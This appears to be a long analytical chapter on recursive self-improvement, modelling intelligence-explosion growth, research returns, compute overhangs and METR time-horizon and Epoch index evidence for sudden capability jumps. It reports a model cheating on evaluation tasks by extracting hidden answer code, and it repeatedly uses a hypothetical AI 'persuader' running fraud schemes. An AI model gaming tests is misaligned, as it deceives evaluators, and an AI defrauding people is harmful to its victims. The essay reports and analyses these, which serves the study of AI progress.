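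Yudkowsky expects the third outcome, mainly because of evidence from human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so he sees no sign that intelligence became much harder to improve. Evolution also couldn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design the next species, whereas an AI could immediately use each gain to improve itself further. He concludes that a self-improving system will either stall without outside help or start improving rapidly, with perhaps only a narrow range between the two.

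The border between stalling and explosive improvement now looks wider than he expected. AI has contributed to its own improvement for a couple of years without doing either. This period may still turn out to be short and end in one or the other, but it has lasted long enough for people to start measuring it.

Yudkowsky also thinks an intelligence explosion could begin with an AI that is very good at computer science but not yet at charismatic manipulation. Self-improvement could therefore start without the AI having any influence over people.

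### A growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the research effort AI supplies using the same computers. For simplicity, suppose AI does all the research. Two numbers then determine whether progress speeds up.

The first, λ, is the return to effort. Doubling effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6 = 1.52 if λ is 0.6, because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. The second, β, describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces a percentage growth rate 29 per cent lower each time A doubles. Together they make the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

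| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 93 per cent | 111 per cent |
| Time for the first ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Time for the next ten | 3.7 | 47 |
| Time for infinitely many | 15 | No limit |

The times in the lower three rows are multiples of the time taken by the first doubling. In the left-hand column, the times for all the doublings, 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + …, add up to 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then, but until it does, progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips. In the right-hand column, ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, so progress keeps slowing down forever.

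A small change in β therefore determines whether progress accelerates. But even accelerating progress can be slow. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes seven and a half years, instead of ten at a constant doubling time. If λ exceeded β by 1, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all the doublings would fit into two years. So a fast takeoff, meaning a move from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, needs more than a self-sustaining loop. The loop must also be strong, or the first doubling very short.

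Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β, which researchers often call r, is above 1. In the first case r is 1.2, and in the second it is 0.8.

### Estimates of the return

One can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought used such estimates to argue that the loop might well sustain itself. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In another Forethought report that year, Davidson and Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

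Other estimates also fall both above and below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, though they warn that their measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. A 2024 estimate for chess programs was 0.83.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to representing all AI progress as one number. The simple model implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

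He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. Suppose research consists of 100 equally long tasks, all of them essential, and AI does 90 of them instantly. People still have to do the other ten, so research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. If AI instead learns to do every task but gets no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so fewer copies of the AI work on each. A shortage of AI workers then limits progress, much as a shortage of people limits an economy with a fixed population.

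For the efficiency condition, Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. This is just above the threshold of 1, and a reduction of about 6 per cent would bring it to 1.

For the capability condition, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in logarithms. He attributes 46 per cent of this to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he also estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The return is then

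(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.31 comes from the distribution of task lengths and 0.61 measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. This is comfortably above 1, but it depends heavily on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research question may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming.

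Since all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49 per cent of them, only capability did in 37 per cent, only efficiency did in 7 per cent, and neither did in 7 per cent.

He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. The figure is close to half mostly because the central estimate is near the threshold and the data on either side of it are poor. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerated, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year when measured by falling prices, but rises by about 9 per cent when gains that depend on the size of the model are left out.

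The calculation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which makes acceleration look easier than it is. But it doesn't include complete automation or AI that chooses research directions better than any person, either of which could make acceleration stronger.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

A different calculation, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't started. They measured models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three effects must be at least 1: how much research effort improves software, how much better software raises the index, and how much a higher index raises research effort. They put the first at 1 and the second at 6.5,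 so the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point on the index.

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it had made little difference at the start. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. To reach 15 per cent a point, AI would have had to make the staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true increase was probably less than 9 per cent a point.

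The return may be rising, though, which an average over 16 points would not show. For example, if the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19 per cent, above the threshold. That split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them work at METR, which describes the calculation as very loose and a first draft in a note on the paper (METR, 2026).

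Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion either, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The loop can weaken as it runs. Suppose training a model has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the other still costs as much as before, so the gains stop once the total cost has halved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of the work much more than others.

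An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at jobs that software can check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at jobs that nobody can check quickly, like persuasion. An AI that had just made itself a hundred times better at designing AI might still have to find out from real people whether its arguments worked.

The wider economy adds slower loops. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data to produce still better AI. A large company can do this on a larger scale than the small persuader, which uses subscriptions to pay for computing power. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think that loops involving chip technology and chip production could eventually become very fast, even if the software loop stalled. But these loops would probably start more gradually, leaving more time to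 notice them.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI companies have begun to publish figures about this, almost all from their own measurements. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic's Favaro and Wright divided the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli points out, they published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings of individual categories.

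A steep rise in the share of research work that is automated needn't bring an equally steep rise in the pace of research. If AI did a quarter of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed. These figures are only a rough guide, because people may have to supervise the AI's share of the work, and AI may also help with theirs.

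Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of what its researchers spend on agents.

| Measure | Change or level | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own speed-up from AI | About fourfold | Anthropic |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
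| Share of research computing used to run coding agents | 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | From near $0 to about $600, February to August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimate of their own speed-up | 1.4-fold to twofold | METR's survey |

The figures on code and spending measure how much people use AI, not how much they achieve with it. An engineer can add eight times as many lines of code without achieving eight times as much. The two estimates of speed-up are more relevant, but people judge their own productivity badly, and a 2025 experiment by METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, so that result doesn't settle whether today's figures are too high.

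More direct tests have had mixed results. AI systems generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to make a program run better, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models it had released in 2025. This matters because some people expect judgement about research to be the last thing AI learns.

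Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design its own successor without people. It adds that this ability isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions expect. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in the company's account along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". He is probably right about both. An AI company has a commercial reason to say that its product does research, but also some reason not to alarm regulators.

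### Unused computing power

An overhang of computing power could produce a large gain in a single step, whereas a feedback loop needs several rounds. Suppose companies own a million chips, and the best available method needs 1,000 of them to run one AI that works as well as a skilled researcher. They can then run 1,000 such AIs. If somebody discovers a method that needs only one chip per AI, the companies can run a million as soon as they install the software, without building any new hardware.

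Yudkowsky's hard takeoff scenario depends on gains of this sort. He supposes that an AI could improve greatly by making better use of the computing power it already has or can quickly obtain, for example by renting it. The overhang grows the longer it takes to discover a better method. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so at that rate, a method discovered five years later could be run on nearly 400 times as much computing power.

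For one insight to cause a jump, however, four conditions must hold together. The new method must work well on existing chips. Whoever has the method must be able to get those chips, which is easier for a company that owns a data centre than for an individual renting computing power. The insight must also arrive nearly complete, because a method that improves in small steps will produce gradual gains. Finally, older methods must have been unable to use the extra computing power well. Otherwise, companies would already have used much of it to build better AI, leaving the new method less room for improvement.

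The last condition is a problem for a jump from language models, because their makers have found ways to use nearly every chip they can buy, leaving few idle. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would still be spectacular.

A shortage of computing power can also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing unless T also increases.

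The same formula can produce an overhang. If T has reached 1,000 while A is still 50, C is 50,000, and an insight that raises A to 1,000 multiplies C by 20. Whether an insight causes a jump therefore depends on whether A or T was limiting progress.

Evidence from language models suggests that efficiency gains from better algorithms have often depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and changes that work better in larger models accounted for a factor of about 2,700. Only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. This counts against the idea that software would keep improving on a fixed set of chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small computers.

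### Harder ideas and slow experiments

The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that each improvement uses up an easy idea. For example, AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. This is a reason to expect r to be low and to fall as the easy ideas run out, but it doesn't refute the growth model, which already includes the effect as β. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip, however intelligent its designer is.

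Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If an experiment takes one day to plan and nine days to run, an AI that plans instantly would shorten the cycle from ten days to nine, an 11 per cent gain in speed. If a million such AIs shared the same chips, most of their experiments would have to wait for computing time.

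AI researchers short of computing power could still plan better experiments, and better algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far thinking can replace computing power, using figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their results range from the two being good substitutes to research needing them in fixed proportions. In the second case, more AI researchers would be useless without more chips, so nobody can yet say whether the need to run experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

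Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues more generally that the need to test ideas limits the value of intelligence. In his model, a researcher picks one idea at a time from a list and tests it. The researcher picks the best idea with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. If a share g of the ideas are good, the chance of picking a good one is q + (1 − q)g.

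If one idea in ten is good, an ordinary researcher with a q of 0.1 picks a good one 19 per cent of the time and a brilliant AI with a q of 0.9 does so 91 per cent of the time, so the AI progresses 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become very rare, the AI's advantage approaches its limit of nine times (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, the advantage for this pair ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When every test took 100 times as long, even an AI that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4, though the two settings also differed slightly in other ways.

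The argument works well for drugs and machines, where even a genius has to wait for cells to grow or metal to crack. It is weaker as a general limit on intelligence, because the model leaves out three possibilities. A cleverer researcher can think of ideas that weren't already on the list, design a quicker test, or work out from old results that a test is unnecessary. The limit on the AI's advantage also depends on how bad the ordinary researcher is. When Luuk compared the AI with a researcher who chose almost at random, the advantage reached about 82-fold.

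Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. The limit applies better to influence, because a persuader still has to wait for people to answer. Luuk also found that in a digital setting, compulsory approvals cut the AI's advantage over the ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because an AI that wastes no time on bad ideas spends most of its time waiting for permission.

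### Large laboratories and lone agents

This applies mainly to companies that already own a lot of computing power. They need it to run AI researchers, do experiments and train the resulting models, and having too little for any one of these can slow the feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company.

The small persuader can't compete with this. If each subscriber pays $10 in total, it would have to sign up 60 new subscribers a day to match what OpenAI's median researcher spends on agents, before paying for experiments or training. It could rewrite its own instructions or adjust a downloaded model, and might improve somewhat. But a large laboratory would probably find the same improvement first, and the persuader's programmer would gain more by waiting for the next model than by trying to build it.

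Byrnes would probably answer that these estimates describe language models, and that the brain-like method he expects would need so little computing power that the cost of chips and experiments would hardly matter. On his view, a low r for language models is not reassuring, because the jump in capability wouldn't depend on the feedback loop.

If he is right about the computing power, the overhang would be enormous, since every large data centre could run many thousands of copies of an AI that needs only a few chips. But most of those copies would belong to whoever owned the data centres. A small team would have an advantage only while it alone had the method, unless its AI could steal or rent enough chips before anyone else caught up.

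## What benchmark and scaling records show about sudden gains

Before AI companies train a larger language model, they can predict fairly well how good it will be at guessing the next token, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks it will be able to do. So an agent could suddenly gain an important ability, such as running a fraud from start to finish, while its next-token prediction improves smoothly.

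### Smooth errors and sudden abilities

Researchers call the smooth regularities scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the average penalty for mispredicting text, the −ln p described earlier, falls by a roughly constant percentage with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, provided the model and its training text grow too. They estimated that the penalty is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the penalty by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. If the penalty starts at 2.5, three such increases bring it to 2.23, 1.99 and 1.77, and the probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 8 to 17 per cent.

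Nothing in those numbers looks like a jump. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the small models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, could do hardly any three-digit addition until their training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then their scores rose steeply.

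Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right hides a model's progress from one correct digit to three. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The researchers could also create "emergent" abilities in networks that process images by choosing a strict enough measure.

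For example, if a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps the agent can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 7 |
| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 69 |
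| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 693 |

Raising accuracy per step from 90 to 99 per cent turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) points out that gains in single-step accuracy can shrink while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially. The last column, which comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5, shows why. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but makes the tasks ten times as long.

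On real tasks, an agent will do better than the table shows if it notices and repairs its mistakes, and worse if it builds on them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that are still hard for leading systems.

Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about where many of the jumps come from, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because what matters to people is whether the whole task gets done. An agent that completes only 19 of the 20 steps in booking a holiday hasn't booked it. Suppose the small persuader runs a 20-step scheme that costs $10 per attempt and brings in $40 when it works. At 90 per cent accuracy per step, it loses about $5 per attempt on average. At 95 per cent it makes about $4, so it can pay for more attempts out of its profits. Its victims would notice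 only that the schemes had started to work, although somebody who had recorded its accuracy on each step could have predicted this.

In practice, it is difficult to predict how task scores will change as models grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed earlier data on this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores followed a predictable pattern in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely.

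Chance can also make gains look sudden. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks repeatedly from different random starting values. On some tasks, networks of the same size tended either to learn the skill or to fail at it, and the probability of learning it changed gradually with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size could therefore see a jump in skill even without a jump in that probability. If large models behave the same way, forecasters can at best estimate the probability that the next one will have a given skill.

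### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons avoid part of the marking problem, because they have no maximum score and express ability in a unit that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's 50 per cent horizon and t is the time a person needs, the odds of success are

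(h/t)^β

where β describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. On a one-hour task the odds are 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, a success rate of 82 per cent. On a 48-hour task the rate is 30 per cent.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the agent usually finishes them much faster. The human times are for newcomers to the project, so someone already familiar with the work might need far less time.

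In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated how fast the horizon was doubling.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The periods overlap, so the difference between the early and recent pace is larger than the table suggests. But the doubling time depends partly on which tasks are used. With the old collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', so the true recent doubling time is probably a little longer than the table shows.

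Measuring progress by how long tasks take people may also have made it look faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about three and a half minutes, so the gains that followed began in this easier range.

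That can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 11 hours 59 minutes a year later. The horizon doubled 3.6 times in that year, or about once every 100 days.

### Where the measurements break down

METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. It has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours, so few of its tasks are hard enough for the best models to fail. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The rest rely on estimates, and METR's March 2026 analysis found that about one in five estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

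Small choices in the analysis greatly affect the estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better. This is because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve implies more success on very long tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the same model's estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

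OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In June 2026, METR reported three different results for the model, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
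| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Counting cheating as success would suggest a large jump, while counting it as failure would show no progress since Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the model wasn't significantly ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI shared.

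So we can't tell from the time horizons whether there was a jump in mid-2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a wider version of this problem, in which leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. The best models then score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Sarma and colleagues recommend following many imperfect measures at once, with monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends.

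### Fitting an S-curve to the same data

An S-curve looks like exponential growth at first, rising faster and faster until its midpoint, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading models and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They concluded that progress might plateau soon. METR says of such fits that growth in the horizon hasn't slowed, and that small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

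Later results contradicted the simple S-curve soon after it appeared. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 109 for xAI's Grok 4, from July, so a midpoint in June implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same tasks in December, though with a wide margin of error, and Opus 4.6 reached nearly 12 hours by February. Even the lower estimate for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 11 minutes, is more than twice that ceiling.

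Ge and colleagues also offer a better version, which multiplies two S-curves. The first represents the basic language model and has its midpoint in November 2024. The second represents reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, and has its midpoint in June 2026. This version stays close to METR's original exponential trend until July 2026 and then flattens.

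Both forecasts were too low for early 2026. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. At that rate, 60 minutes in February 2025 would have become about 3 hours 17 minutes a year later, less than a third of what METR measured. Results after July are the real test of the two-part curve. METR updated its chart in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The plateau that the curve predicted hasn't appeared, though four months is a short time to look for one.

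Ge and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out continued exponential growth. They point out that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's and that the two groups measured errors differently, so comparing the fits isn't fair.

Their explanation of exponential growth is also more useful than their forecast. They prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially at first and levels off once the last midpoint has passed. Suppose each new technique improves AI tenfold over two years and then yields no further gains. If someone finds a new technique every two years, AI keeps improving at the same exponential rate, but improvement would stop within two years of the last discovery. A smooth record is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks, because it may depend on continued breakthroughs, which nobody can guarantee. Bengio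 and colleagues likewise think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra for a jump

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is better for detecting a jump in late 2026, because it combines many tests and remains useful after models reach the top score on one of them. The highest score on the index rose from 162 in April 2026 to 167 in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The trend since late 2024 had been about 14 points a year, which implied a rise of 5 to 5.5 points over the same period.

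The test used for ships and explosives gives a discontinuity of about zero here. Astra's five-point gain equals 4.3 months of progress at the old rate, and it took a little over four months. To count as even a ten-year jump, the gain would have had to be about 140 points, 28 times larger than it was.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the next record, scoring 174 on its release on 9 November. They now give Astra's score as 169. Epoch has changed its statistical method, but this moved scores by only about one point on average. At the old rate, a 5-point gain would have taken 130 days, but this one took 67. That put Fable 5.2 about two months ahead of the trend, which Bogaart and colleagues call notable, though they warn that it is "just one data point".

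Two months is tiny compared with the historical cases. It's also less than the six-month advance that restarted the stalled persuader's growth in the earlier example. The two aren't strictly comparable, though, because a point on the index isn't a fixed percentage improvement in anything.

### Jumps inside a smooth average

An index can rise smoothly even if every skill it measures appears suddenly. If an index averaged 100 tests, and each month a new model went from 0 to 100 per cent on one test that its predecessors couldn't do, the index would rise by one point a month and no model would be ahead of the trend. But the score on any single test would stay at 0, in most cases for years, and then jump to 100 in one month.

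METR's data contain something close to this. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When METR compared Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, released about two months later, it found abrupt changes on several of its published tasks. The success rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent on training a small chat model, and from 0 to 83 per cent on one task that involved finding a formula to fit some data. On another task it stayed at zero. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

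Astra's record is similar. Its gain on Epoch's index was ordinary, but the best score on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar games, had risen from under 1 per cent to nearly 63 per cent in six months.

Cybersecurity is a more worrying case. Britain's AISI found in its May 2026 analysis *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. Epoch's overall index didn't show a comparable break, as one would expect if progress is uneven. Hacking is also among the skills that could most help a small agent get money or access. However, AISI's tasks have checkable goals, such as breaking into a particular system, so a surge in hacking ability doesn't imply one in persuasion.

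AI time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of task. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nobody has published a time horizon for building trust with strangers, so nobody knows whether AI will be able to do it independently with the next model or only years from now.

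### A change in speed

A trend can speed up without any single model being a surprise, and this can matter more than a discontinuity, though it doesn't count as one. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 196.5 days grows 13-fold, while one that doubles every 88.6 days grows about 300-fold. A forecast made in 2024 from the older rate would have been far too low by 2026, even without a ten-year jump. Epoch also finds that its index has risen faster since companies introduced reasoning models in late 2024.

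Progress may have sped up again since then. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and attributes most of it to AI's help with the research.

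If the whole frontier had sped up by the same factor, the trend would be about 27 points a year. At that rate, scores would rise 4.9 points in the 67 days between Astra and Fable 5.2, which is almost exactly what happened. A model two months ahead of the old trend may therefore fit a new, faster trend. The match could easily be a coincidence, since it rests on one model and combines two slightly different indexes.

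METR's figure calls for caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR says that AI might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it is very unsure of this number. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

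The evidence also depends on models the public hasn't used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and continued at the same rate as before. That view is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Those models also show how steady progress inside a company can look sudden from outside, as it did with AlphaGo. For example, if a company trains three models in four months and releases only the last, its customers see the improvements from all three at once.

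### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that all these charts mislead because benchmark tasks are chosen so that a computer can mark them. He argues that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research.

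OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the success rates of agents working without human help.

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

Success at least roughly doubled in seven months, which doesn't look like stagnation, but the level of success still supports Naam. Putting these figures into METR's formula, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. Both are well below METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which was 11.3 hours.

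The same calculation suggests why people can disagree about how fast agents are improving when they look at these records. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's charts. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. The exact minutes mean little, since the estimate extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI measured. Still, Naam bases his complaint about slow growth on the 80 per cent standard, and an agent could become much better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming much more dependable.

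Which standard matters depends on how much damage a failure does. A company that lets an agent manage its payroll needs far more than 80 per cent reliability, but a fraudster can make do with far less than 50 per cent, since failed attempts cost little and one success may pay for hundreds of them. So the small persuader might benefit from a new ability long before it is reliable enough for legitimate businesses.

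The persuader would benefit less if persuasion is one of the skills that improve slowly. In METR's November update, models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models lag on such tasks because success is hard to check, the persuader is more likely to make sudden progress at getting clicks and payments than at earning lasting trust.

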